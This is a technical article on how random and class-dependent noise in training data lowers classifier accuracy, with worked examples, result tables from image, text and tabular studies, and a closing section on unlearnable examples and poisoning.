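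It is unclear whether stored noise reduces clean accuracy more or less than fresh noise. If a network memorised the damaged images and learned nothing general from them, its accuracy might be near the deletion baseline. Fresh noise is harder to memorise, so training on it is more likely to make the whole network discard fine detail, including detail that would help on clean images. Fresh noise could therefore be more harmful than stored noise.

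Augmentation can also differ from stored noise by letting the model see clean images. Some experiments add fresh noise to half of each training batch. If that half is chosen at random, every image appears clean in about half of the epochs, whereas a damaged dataset no longer contains the clean version of a corrupted image. All the measurements below come from augmentation, so they are only a proxy for the effect of stored noise.

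### A linear example

Noise with no connection to the class can still mislead a classifier, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two equally common classes have their centres at (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). Within each class, the two features are independent and normally distributed around the class centre. The first feature is broad, with a variance of 1, and the second is narrow, with a variance of 0.01.

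Used alone, the narrow feature classifies 97.7% of examples correctly and the broad feature 84.1%. The narrow feature does better because its class centres, though only 0.4 apart, are separated by four of its standard deviations, while the broad feature's centres are separated by only two of its own.

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for fitting a straight boundary, weights each feature by the gap between the class means divided by the variance within a class. Up to a common factor, the weights are 1/1 = 1 for the broad feature and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the narrow one. For weights $w$, class centres $\pm m$ and clean variances $v$, the accuracy on clean data is

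$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1m_1+w_2m_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2v_1+w_2^2v_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below $t$. With weights of 1 and 20 this is $\Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%, the best that any linear rule can do here.

Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to 20% of the training examples raises the average variance within a class by εσ² = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for each feature. The broad feature's variance rises only from 1 to 1.05, but the narrow feature's rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The fitted weights become 0.95 and 3.3, so the narrow feature has 3.5 times the weight of the broad one instead of 20 times. Accuracy on clean test data is $\Phi(1.60)$, or 94.6%.

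Accuracy falls by 4.1 points, although every label is correct and four in five training examples have no added noise. The narrow feature is still just as informative in the test data, but the fitted rule gives it too little weight. With unlimited data, deleting the noisy fifth would restore accuracy to 98.7%, so the whole loss comes from keeping those examples.

If both features had the same variance, the noise would not reduce accuracy, because it would raise both variances equally and shrink both weights by the same factor, leaving the boundary unchanged. Noise reduces accuracy in this model when the useful signal lies in a direction of low variance.

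Accuracy also drops abruptly as σ increases. With 20% of the examples affected, the loss is 0.02 points at σ = 0.1, 0.3 points at σ = 0.2 and 9.8 points at σ = 1. The loss becomes noticeable as εσ² approaches 0.01, the variance of the narrow feature.

A neural network might do better than this linear rule. Discriminant analysis fits one average spread per class, so a few very noisy examples distort its estimate of how the clean ones are spread. A more flexible model could fit the tightly clustered clean examples and the more scattered noisy ones separately, and keep nearly the original boundary where the clean examples are dense.

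Fine texture in photographs is something like a narrow feature, because most of the variation between images lies in broad areas of light and dark. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale of detail, so it obscures the texture first. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, found that networks trained with Gaussian noise learn to filter out fine detail in their early layers. On test images reduced to only their fine detail, these networks did worse than networks trained without noise. Lopes and colleagues suggest that the discarded detail could explain the lower accuracy on clean images.

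### Measured accuracy on clean images

The following measurements date from 2019 to 2023. They come from studies that mainly tested how well classifiers withstand noisy images or deliberate attacks, and clean accuracy was often a side result. Ford et al. and Lopes et al. drew a separate σ for each image, between 0 and an upper limit. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) used one fixed σ and added noise either to all images or to half of each batch.

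Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested stronger noise in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks, such as ship against truck, and trained a small network on each. They drew the noise uniformly from a ball in the 3,072-dimensional space of images. In that many dimensions, each coordinate of the noise is almost exactly Gaussian, so the results are good evidence about Gaussian noise. Ball radii of 3.2, 16 and 32 correspond to σ of about 0.058, 0.29 and 0.58. The table gives averages over the nine tasks for which they published results with noise.

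ImageNet, the larger dataset in the table, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracies are percentages on clean test images, and losses are in percentage points.

| Study | Data and network | σ | Images with noise | Trained clean | Trained with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues | CIFAR-10 pairs, small VGG-type | 0.058 | all | 93.3 | 92.7 | 0.6 |
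| same | same | 0.29 | all | 93.3 | 88.1 | 5.2 |
| same | same | 0.58 | all | 93.3 | 84.7 | 8.6 |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.05 | all | 95.1 | 92.5 | 2.6 |
| same | same | 0.1 | half | 95.1 | 93.2 | 1.9 |
| Lopes and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0 to 0.1 | all | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.1 |
| same | CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 0 to 0.1 | all | 96.8 | 94.6 | 2.2 |
| same | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0 to 0.1 | all | 76.4 | 75.6 | 0.8 |
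| same | ImageNet, ResNet-200 | 0 to 0.1 | all | 78.6 | 78.7 | −0.1 |
| same | same | 0 to 0.2 | all | 78.6 | 78.1 | 0.5 |
| Ford and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0 to 0.1 | all | 75.9 | 75.5 | 0.4 |
| same | same | 0 to 0.2 | all | 75.9 | 75.2 | 0.7 |
| same | same | 0 to 0.4 | all | 75.9 | 74.2 | 1.7 |
| same | same | 0 to 0.6 | all | 75.9 | 73.3 | 2.6 |
| same | same | 0 to 0.8 | all | 75.9 | 72.4 | 3.5 |
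| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 0.5 | half | 76.1 | 75.9 | 0.2 |

On ten-class CIFAR-10, mild noise lowers accuracy by about 2 to 2.5 points. Noise with σ = 0.058 has the same power as random bit flips at $p$ = 1%, so bit flips at that rate might cause a roughly similar loss if they affected every image. At a similar noise level, the two-class tasks lose less accuracy, probably because telling two classes apart takes less detail than telling ten apart.

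The two CIFAR-10 results from Kireev and colleagues do not fit the εσ² rule. Noise of 0.1 on half the images has twice the εσ² of noise of 0.05 on all of them, yet it reduced accuracy less. They attribute this to a network specialising in one noise level when it trains only on noisy images. The network trained at σ = 0.05 had its lowest average loss on test images with nearly that much noise, and a higher loss on cleaner ones. Keeping half of each batch clean reduced this problem.

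In a partly corrupted dataset, a large majority of the images are usually clean. Most rows of the table have ε = 1, so they may overstate the loss from noise in a small fraction of a dataset. Images made entirely of noise are an extreme case with separate measurements.

ImageNet networks tolerate much stronger noise than CIFAR-10 networks. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 3.5 points with σ up to 0.8, which has the same power as a constant σ of 0.46. Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost 5.2 points at 0.29, on an easier task. Image size is a likely reason. An object part that spans a tenth of the picture's width is about 3 pixels wide in a CIFAR-10 image and 22 in an image 224 pixels wide, and averaging over the part reduces the noise by the same factors.

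That comparison also weakens a broader claim by Sutton and colleagues, who conclude that noise during training significantly degrades accuracy in "genuinely high-dimensional settings" but tested training noise only on CIFAR-10. ImageNet pictures have many more dimensions, yet accuracy on them appears to fall less, so the number of dimensions alone cannot determine the loss. On the reasoning above, it matters more whether the extra pixels repeat information that the noise would otherwise hide.

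The accuracy loss varies widely between pairs of classes. At σ = 0.58, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 77.3% on ship against truck, but only from 96.7% to 91.4% on frog against horse. An average over classes can thus hide a severe loss in a few of them. Each task has only 2,000 test images, so differences of about a point between tasks mean little, but this gap is far larger.

Accuracy on the training images, measured without noise, helps to identify the cause. It fell from 99.6% to 87.9% at the highest noise level in the nine two-class tasks, and Ford and colleagues report a fall from 91.5% to 84.6% on ImageNet. A strong penalty on steep outputs would produce this drop. If the networks had memorised the noise, training accuracy could well have stayed high, with a loss only on new images.

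ImageNet accuracies usually come from 50,000 test images, so the smallest losses in the table, those below about half a point, are hard to distinguish from chance. The network in the last row had also already trained on clean ImageNet before Rusak and colleagues continued its training with noise on half of each batch. Its loss of 0.2 points is therefore weak evidence about how a network would perform if it learned from damaged data from the beginning.

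Noise that covers only part of an image may do no harm. Lopes and colleagues also added noise with σ up to 1 to a random 25-pixel-wide square in each 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image. The Wide ResNet reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 96.2% without noise. On ImageNet, the same technique lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%. The network can still learn from the fine detail in the intact part of each image. Damage confined to one region of a sensor could have a similarly mild effect, although a faulty region would stay in the same place from image to image.

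All these networks are convolutional, so they slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers, a newer design, divide the image into patches and learn which patches to combine. They may depend on fine detail more or less than convolutional networks do, so the losses in the table are not reliable estimates for them.

### Accuracy on noisy test images

Some papers report a much larger drop because their test images are noisy too. The ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained with σ up to 0.8 scored 72.4% on clean test images and 54.0% on noisy ones. Against the clean baseline of 75.9%, the actual accuracy loss was 3.5 points, but using the score on noisy images would put it at 21.9.

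Randomised smoothing is a defence against deliberately altered inputs. A smoothed classifier adds noise to many copies of each test input, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. Its accuracy therefore includes the effect of noise at test time, so it also cannot be compared with the accuracy losses in the table. According to Rusak and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that training with Gaussian noise can support a provable defence of this kind.

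Training noise can also do harm that doesn't show up in clean test accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast. A network trained on clean images scored 85.7%, while one trained with σ up to 0.1 scored 19.4%. Lowering the contrast shrinks every difference between pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences has little left to use. Fog, which also lowers contrast, had a similar effect. Noisy training data could therefore reduce a camera system's accuracy in poor visibility far more than its results on clear images suggest.

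### Sound and tables of measurements

The lesson of the linear example applies to other kinds of data, but the noise level must be judged against the scale of each signal. Speech has most of its power at low frequencies, while sounds such as "s" and "f" differ mainly at high ones. In an invented example, the upper half of the frequency range holds 1% of the power in a set of recordings, and the added noise has 1% of the total power, spread evenly across the range. The signal is then about 200 times as strong as the noise in the lower half, but only twice as strong in the upper half. A classifier that needs the upper half could lose accuracy from noise that would sound faint to a listener.

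In tables of measurements, the accuracy loss depends heavily on whether the noise is added before or after the data are standardised. Many people standardise such data before training, dividing each feature by its overall standard deviation so that all features have the same spread. In the linear example, this stretches the narrow feature more than sixfold relative to the broad one. Noise of σ = 0.5 on 20% of the standardised examples would then reduce accuracy by about 0.01 points instead of 4.1. But if a faulty instrument adds the noise before standardisation, the stretching enlarges the noise along with the signal and gives no protection.

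## How accuracy falls as the corrupted fraction grows

Replacing a training example's input entirely with noise usually hurts an image classifier about as much as deleting the example. For a network with 5% error, corrupting a tenth of a large training set this way lowers accuracy by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, and corrupting half lowers it by one to two points. Unless stated otherwise, the corruption in this section is random, affects inputs rather than labels, and is unrelated to the class.

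### What training does with an input that has no signal

Suppose a fault replaces a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with random pixels and leaves the labels alone. One noise image labelled "cat" then has nothing in common with another, but both still produce gradients. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's ten output scores $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}=q-e_y,$$

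where $q$ holds the ten predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A training step therefore raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the rest.

All ten labels are about equally common among the noise images, and the pixels are unrelated to the labels. Averaged over labels, $e_y$ is 1/10 for every class, so the average gradient is $q-1/10$. This only moves the network towards predicting 10% for each class when the input is noise. It does little harm if the network can distinguish noise from photographs, which is easy because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours.

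The individual gradients also scatter around this average in unrelated directions, and the length of the sum of $m$ unrelated vectors of equal length grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. For 5,000 noise images, the sum is about 71 times as long as one gradient. Gradients from clean images point partly in the same direction because the images share patterns such as ears and wheels. If this shared part were 1% of each gradient's length, the shared parts from 45,000 clean images would add up to 450 times the length of one gradient. This calculation holds the weights fixed, so it describes early training best.

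Once the network classifies most clean images correctly, their gradients shrink and the noise images have relatively more influence on training. A noise image on which the network predicts 10% for each class still has a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. If the average loss on clean images has fallen to 0.05, the noise images account for 84% of the total training loss at ε = 0.1. The noise images are the same in every epoch, so the network can reduce the loss further by memorising each one.

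A network can memorise a noise image labelled "cat" while hardly changing its response to other images, because the noise image is almost uncorrelated with them. Two independent noise images of 3,072 values typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.02, and the correlation between a noise image and a photograph is about as small. To memorise thousands of noise images this way, the network needs enough spare weights.

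### Experiments with pure noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that ordinary networks have that capacity. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training image with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the real pixels, then trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights. The network reached zero training error with unchanged training settings, and it began to converge sooner than one trained on real photographs with random labels. They suggest that noise images are easier to separate because they lie farther apart than photographs of the same category.

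They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any chosen outputs on $n$ distinct examples of $d$ values each. The construction has three parts:

1. A set of $d$ weights projects each example onto a line, at a different point for each.
2. Each of $n$ hidden units has a threshold just below one of the points. The unit outputs zero below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it.
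3. The lowest example activates only one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The $n$ output weights can therefore be chosen in order, each one correcting the output for one more example without affecting the earlier ones.

For the CIFAR-10 training set, the theorem's construction needs 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the network that Zhang and colleagues trained. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, while the experiment shows that gradient descent can find ones that fit pure noise.

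A network that fits its training data perfectly may still make either good or useless predictions. Without any added measures against overfitting, the same type of network fitted the real CIFAR-10 training set perfectly and scored 85.8% on test images. Trained on random labels, it again fitted the training set perfectly but scored 9.8%, no better than guessing. Researchers are still studying why a perfect fit is so often harmless on real data, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats these experiments as a central puzzle.

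In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced the inputs of 20% to 80% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with matched Gaussian noise. Accuracy on held-out validation data fell as the corrupted fraction rose. On clean MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units each was already close to its best accuracy, but the noisy versions of both datasets needed larger networks to reach theirs. Arpit and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network can fit the noise without interfering with what it learns from real data.

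They take the fall in validation accuracy as a sign that noise interferes somewhat with learning. The experiment cannot establish this, because replacing 80% of the images with noise also removes 80% of the real ones. A network trained only on the remaining fifth would have lost accuracy too. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with that network, the deletion baseline.

Arpit and colleagues also found evidence that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise individual examples. They trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, whereas with noise inputs the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce, so one epoch had not made some noise images easier than others.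 The clearest sign that memorisation happens late came from datasets with random labels, where validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined. Memorising noise images late in training may do less harm, since they look nothing like the validation images.

Noise in the training set also made predictions easier to change, which clean accuracy does not measure. The more noise a training set contained, the more validation images there were whose predicted class could change with an alteration of 0.3 grey levels per pixel or less, which is too small to see.

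### Adding noise images to a complete dataset

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added white-noise images with random labels to the full CIFAR-10 training set, so the number of clean examples stayed constant as the corrupted fraction grew. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on this data, and its accuracy did not fall at any ratio of noise to clean images they tested.

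If there are α added images for each clean one, the corrupted fraction is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

so one noise image per clean image gives ε = 50%. But this is a different situation from damage to half of an existing dataset. Rolnick and colleagues' network still had all 50,000 clean images, whereas a fault that ruins half of them leaves only 25,000. Their result is evidence that the noise images themselves do little harm. It does not imply that losing the originals is free.

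Adding mislabelled images lowered accuracy more when they resembled the images that the network had to classify. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, lowered accuracy only about half as much when given random CIFAR-10 labels as mislabelled photographs from CIFAR-10 itself. A lightly damaged photograph with a wrong label would therefore probably do more harm than pure noise with a wrong label, even though the photograph contains more information.

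For each amount of noise, Rolnick and colleagues also chose the best of four learning rates, which set the size of each training step. More noise generally called for a lower rate. Someone who does not know that a dataset is damaged would not make this adjustment and might lose some accuracy.

Rolnick and colleagues tested whether the gradients from wrong labels cancel out when training on MNIST digits. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 made a small convolutional network more robust, as expected if random gradients cancel more fully in a larger average. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by removing the wrongly labelled examples and adding their exact average effect to the loss. Accuracy then did not decrease, however much noise they simulated. For finite batches, they describe noise as reducing the effective batch size, so that a batch of 128 with many noisy examples gives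 a gradient as unreliable as that of a smaller clean batch.

Both results suggest that having too few clean examples does more damage than having too many meaningless ones. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean digits to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten randomly labelled digits for every clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

### Estimating the loss from the deletion baseline

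If a ruined example is worth nothing but does no harm, the accuracy after corruption equals the deletion baseline. Its value depends on how a network's error falls as the training set grows. A common approximation is a power law, in which error is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ clean examples. If the network has error $E_0$ on the complete dataset, keeping only a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples gives

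$$\text{accuracy loss}=E_0\left[(1-\varepsilon)^{-\beta}-1\right].$$

For small ε, the increase in error is approximately $\beta\,\varepsilon\,E_0$. With an illustrative β of 0.35 and an initial error of 5%, corrupting 10% of the examples multiplies the error by $0.9^{-0.35}=1.038$, raising it to 5.19%. Corrupting half of them multiplies it by 1.27. The table gives the estimated loss in percentage points for three values of β.

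| Corrupted fraction ε | Clean images left of 50,000 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.35 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49,500 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 45,000 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

Accuracy falls slowly at first because each additional example improves accuracy less in a large dataset than in a small one. At ε = 10%, the drop is so small that an experiment with five clean and five corrupted runs might not detect it.

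Real learning curves are less regular than this formula. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) reports the error of a classifier trained on different numbers of noisy CIFAR-10 images. The error was 71.1% with 1,000 images, 60.4% with 5,000, 46.2% with 10,000 and 35.8% with 35,000. These figures give a β of about 0.1 up to 5,000 images, 0.39 between 5,000 and 10,000, and 0.2 beyond that. The task is much harder than classifying clean photographs, so these exponents may not apply elsewhere, but they suggest that extrapolating one value of β over a wide range is risky. The loss of accuracy also depends on the initial error. Cutting the training set by 29%, from 35,000 images to 25,000, raised the error by 2.7 points here because it was already high.

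The estimate also assumes that corruption leaves the mix of classes unchanged.

### Corrupted examples that still help, or mislead

Most randomly damaged images keep some of their signal, and then the loss can be smaller than the deletion estimate. One way to allow for this is to say that a corrupted example is worth a fraction $w$ of a clean one:

$$\text{accuracy loss}=E_0\left[\big(1-\varepsilon(1-w)\big)^{-\beta}-1\right].$$

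The weight $w$ is how much a corrupted image is worth in training relative to a clean one, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for an undamaged image. When half the images are corrupted (ε = 50%), the accuracy loss is 1.4 points if $w$ = 0 and 0.5 points if $w$ = 0.5.

Measurements of Gaussian noise give a rough estimate of $w$. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of σ = 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 image, error rose from 4.9% to 7.5%. With β = 0.35, training on 30% as many clean images should give the same error, so $w$ is about 0.3. At ε = 10%, the formula gives a loss of a little over 0.1 points, compared with nearly 0.2 for deleting the noisy images. $w$ may be higher in a mostly clean dataset, where a network is less likely to specialise in one noise level.

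When ε = 100%, deleting every corrupted image leaves no training data, so the deletion baseline is 10% accuracy on a ten-class task. The networks of Tahmassebpur and colleagues did far better when every training image was heavily corrupted, because weak signals in many images add up. In an MNIST experiment with 97% of pixels replaced, they plotted the ratio of signal power to noise power against the number of training images times the number of pixels per image, on logarithmic axes. The slope was 1.03, close to the 1 predicted by their formula for this effect.

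A negative $w$ means that the corrupted examples harm training and deleting them would be better, as with the noisy fifth of the data in the earlier linear example. With $w$ = −0.5, the formula gives a loss of 3.1 points at ε = 50%, more than twice the deletion estimate. There is no reason to think $w$ stays constant as ε changes, so these figures only illustrate the possible range.

### Accuracy measured at different corrupted fractions

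Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the corrupted fraction ε of the CIFAR-10 training images across nine levels from 0% to 100%, and trained a ResNet-18 ten times at each level. They built the noisy training sets in advance, so their procedure appears closer to stored damage than the experiments that draw new noise each time an image is used.

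With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, accuracy on clean test images stayed fairly stable across the whole range of corrupted fractions. With σ = 0.3 and 0.5, it fell, mostly when the fraction was high. This is as expected if corrupted images contribute less as the noise gets stronger, and their contribution matters more when there are fewer clean ones.

They also tested salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or fully white, much as flips in the top bits of stored pixels do. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, changing a fraction $r$ of them to black or white gives a mean squared error of $r/3$, almost exactly that of random bit flips at a bit error rate of $p=r$. Networks of this type reached about 93% accuracy on clean data. Training with 5% of pixels altered lowered accuracy on clean images to about 92%, and training with 20% altered lowered it to about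 91%.

Salt-and-pepper noise is only roughly comparable to bit flips. At 20%, it leaves 80% of pixels intact, whereas independent bit flips at $p$ = 20% leave only 17% of colour values unchanged. The bit flips also reduce contrast twice as much, so they could be more harmful at the same rate.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues kept the version of each network that had the lowest validation loss during training. If networks memorise noise late in training, then training them to the end might have given slightly worse results.

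Corrupting a small fraction of the training images also improved accuracy on noisy test images. A network trained only on clean images scored about 25% on test images with 20% salt-and-pepper noise. Adding the same noise to 10% or 20% of the training images raised that score to about 91%. This would help classify images from a camera that sometimes produces such noise, even if accuracy on clean images fell a little.

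### Missing and random words

Liu and Ma (2025), in *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*, fitted a curve to the accuracy of text classifiers as corruption increased. They kept the weights of BERT, a language model that turns sentences into numbers, fixed and trained small classifiers on its output for eight language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each word in the training sentences had a probability $p$ of being replaced with a placeholder for a missing word, while the labels stayed correct.

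Here $p$ is the share of words missing from every example, so it measures the severity of the corruption, not the corrupted fraction ε or the bit error rate.

The score was the average result over the eight tasks, after subtracting the score expected from guessing on the tasks measured by accuracy. Liu and Ma fitted

$$S=a\left(1-e^{-\lambda(1-p)}\right),$$

with $a$ = 0.475 and λ = 3.5. The fit explains 99.5% of the variation in the scores ($R^2$ = 0.995).

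| Share of words missing, $p$ | Measured score | Fitted score | Fall from $p$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.467 | 0.461 | – |
| 10% | 0.459 | 0.455 | 2% |
| 30% | 0.428 | 0.434 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.391 | 0.393 | 16% |
| 70% | 0.319 | 0.310 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.165 | 0.141 | 65% |
| 100% | 0.008 | 0 | 98% |

Liu and Ma derive the curve by treating learning as the discovery of patterns. Suppose a pattern would appear $\lambda$ times on average in the clean training data. Corruption hides each appearance with probability $p$, which leaves an average of $\lambda(1-p)$. If appearances are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of never seeing the pattern is $e^{-\lambda(1-p)}$. They assume that the score is proportional to the share of patterns seen at least once, which gives the curve.

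The derivation is less convincing than the fit. It gives every pattern the same frequency, although some word combinations are far more common than others. A mixture of frequencies can produce a different shape. If the number of patterns with frequency λ is proportional to $\lambda^{\beta-1}$, for instance, adding up the chances of missing them gives

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda^{\beta-1}e^{-\lambda x}\,d\lambda\;\propto\;x^{-\beta},$$

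where $x$ is the share of the data that survives. This is the power law behind the deletion estimate, so the two formulas rest on different assumptions about how common the patterns are.

The derivation also implies that more data can fully make up for corruption, since twice as many sentences would double λ and exactly offset the loss of half the words. But in Liu and Ma's experiments, larger training sets recovered only part of the lost score, and the amount of data needed to reach a given score rose exponentially with $p$. This may be because missing words change the meaning of a sentence, so the classifier learns from inputs that differ systematically from the complete sentences in the test. The curve is best regarded as a good description of these tasks, not a general law.

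The other task was to control the traffic lights at a simulated road junction. The controller learned by trial and error from a map of which stretches of road were occupied. When vehicles went undetected at random, the controller outperformed a fixed schedule until about 80% of them were missing. When random values replaced entries in the map instead, it did worse than the fixed schedule once the noise level exceeded 10%. Random values did much more harm than missing vehicles, plausibly because the controller can't distinguish a false vehicle from a real one.

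That contrast probably overstates the danger to a classifier. Liu and Ma added noise to the rewards as well as to the map, and the controller uses the reward to learn whether it did well, much as a classifier uses a label. Errors in traffic control can also build up, because each decision affects the queues the controller faces next.

The location of the missing data also made a large difference. Hiding the 70% of each lane farthest from the junction barely affected performance, but hiding more reduced it sharply. The percentage of missing values is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much performance depended on them.

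### Noisy features in tables

Noise in tabular data has caused more abrupt losses. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) trained five kinds of classifier on corrupted data and tested them on clean data. They added Gaussian noise to every value in the numerical columns and changed a growing share of the entries in the categorical columns to another category chosen at random. The three datasets covered bank credit (1,000 people), contraceptive choice (1,473) and customers leaving a telephone company (7,032).

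The study measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, averaged over the classes. On the contraceptive data, all five classifiers held up until the data's accuracy fell to about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means clean, then declined more steeply and eventually did worse than a simple baseline. On the telephone data, the two linear models were stable at first, then deteriorated rapidly. On the credit data, four classifiers were fairly robust at first, but the neural network's F1 score dropped by more than 10% after only a little noise.

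The noise scaling may explain some of these sudden drops. The noise's standard deviation was a multiple of each column's mean, so the damage depended on where the column's scale placed zero. At the lowest noise setting, 0.1, the standard deviation was 32% of the mean. For ages with a mean of 35 and a spread of 11 years, the noise would be as large as the real variation. For calendar years near 2000, it would be more than 600 years, which would make the column useless.

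The neural network may also have been at a disadvantage, because Budach and colleagues describe standardising the inputs only for one of the linear models. Without standardisation, a column of loan amounts in the thousands, along with its noise, can dominate a network's first layer. The credit test set had only 200 people, so differences of a few points are unreliable, though a drop of more than 10% is harder to attribute to chance.

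These datasets are tiny compared with CIFAR-10, so averaging over examples removes less of the noise. *QuAIL* (2026) tests a training method for tables with unreliable columns on 50 datasets. It reports particularly clear gains on small datasets, where corrupted features can severely distort the available information. Size alone may not explain this pattern, because small datasets also tend to differ from large ones in subject and number of columns.

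### Dataset size

The same corrupted fraction can add much more error on a small dataset than on a large one. With β = 0.35 and an error of 5% at 50,000 images, the power law predicts an error of 19.7% at 1,000 images. Ruining half the images would raise the error by 1.4 percentage points for the larger set and 5.4 for the smaller one.

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that percentages are also misleading for deliberate attacks. They studied poison optimised to make a network misclassify chosen images, rather than random noise that lowers its overall accuracy. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the training set, the attacks' success varied considerably, but with no consistent trend across methods, and the ranking of some attacks reversed. They concluded that an equal poisoned percentage does not make results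 from datasets of different sizes comparable.

When corruption is random, the number of clean examples left is often a better guide to accuracy than the percentage lost. Five thousand corrupted images are a minor problem if 45,000 clean ones remain, but a serious one if only 500 do.

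## Why class-wise noise, wrong labels and optimised poison do more damage

Noise too faint to see can reduce a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to chance if the noise depends on the class and covers every training image. Equally strong noise that doesn't depend on the class does almost no harm. Wrong labels and optimised poison can also do far more damage per example than random corruption, because they consistently push training in the same wrong direction.

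### The same noise with and without a link to the class

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, looked for a way to publish photographs that a network cannot learn from. They limited every change to 8 grey levels out of 255, which people do not normally notice. They drew their random noise uniformly between −8 and +8 levels, a standard deviation of 0.018 on a 0-to-1 scale. They tested sample-wise and class-wise versions on CIFAR-10 with correct labels.

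The network was robust to sample-wise noise on every image, but with class-wise noise of the same strength it stopped learning anything useful after about epoch 15. Nobody could tell from a single image which kind of noise it carried.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports that a network trained with class-wise random noise scored 10.46% on clean images, about the same as guessing, and 100% on images with the same noise added. The noise moved every value by the full 8 levels, up or down, so it had three times the power of Huang and colleagues' uniform noise.

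The 100% score is dangerous in practice because someone who receives such a dataset and sets part of it aside for validation will see a perfect result. The same problem limits early stopping, which halts training when accuracy on held-out images peaks. Huang and colleagues found that stopping at about epoch 15 largely avoids the harm from class-wise random noise, but they measured accuracy on clean images, and held-out images with the same noise would give no reason to stop.

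A network learns the pattern because using it reliably lowers the training loss. All 5,000 cat images contain the same pattern, so their gradients for it point in the same direction and add up to 5,000 times the effect of one image. With 5,000 unrelated patterns, the combined effect is only about 71 times that of one image, because the sum of unrelated gradients grows with the square root of their number.

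Faintness is little protection, because a network can add up evidence from thousands of pixel values. Let $v_k$ be the pattern for class $k$, with each of its $d$ values equal to $+\delta$ or $-\delta$. A simple linear rule multiplies an image by each pattern, value by value, sums the products and chooses the class with the largest sum. The matching pattern contributes $d\delta^2$ to its own sum. The picture underneath contributes a random amount of about $\delta s\sqrt{d}$, where $s$ is the spread of its pixel values around their average. The ratio is

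$$\frac{d\delta^2}{\delta s\sqrt{d}}=\frac{\delta\sqrt{d}}{s}.$$

For CIFAR-10, with $d$ = 3,072, δ = 8/255 and $s$ of about 0.25, the ratio is 7, so the pattern outweighs the image. When Zhu and colleagues applied this rule to CIFAR-10 images with class-wise noise, it classified 49,963 of 50,000 correctly (99.9%). The best linear classifier they trained on the clean images got 46.5% right. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a pattern of about one grey level would give the same ratio.

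Zhu and colleagues also prove that a linear rule can separate all the noisy images with a probability of at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\delta^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right),$$

for $N$ images in $C$ classes. At CIFAR-10's size the expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. With 50,000 images and ten classes, it becomes informative only for pictures larger than about 290 by 290 pixels. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is therefore the experiment.

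### Noise as a shortcut

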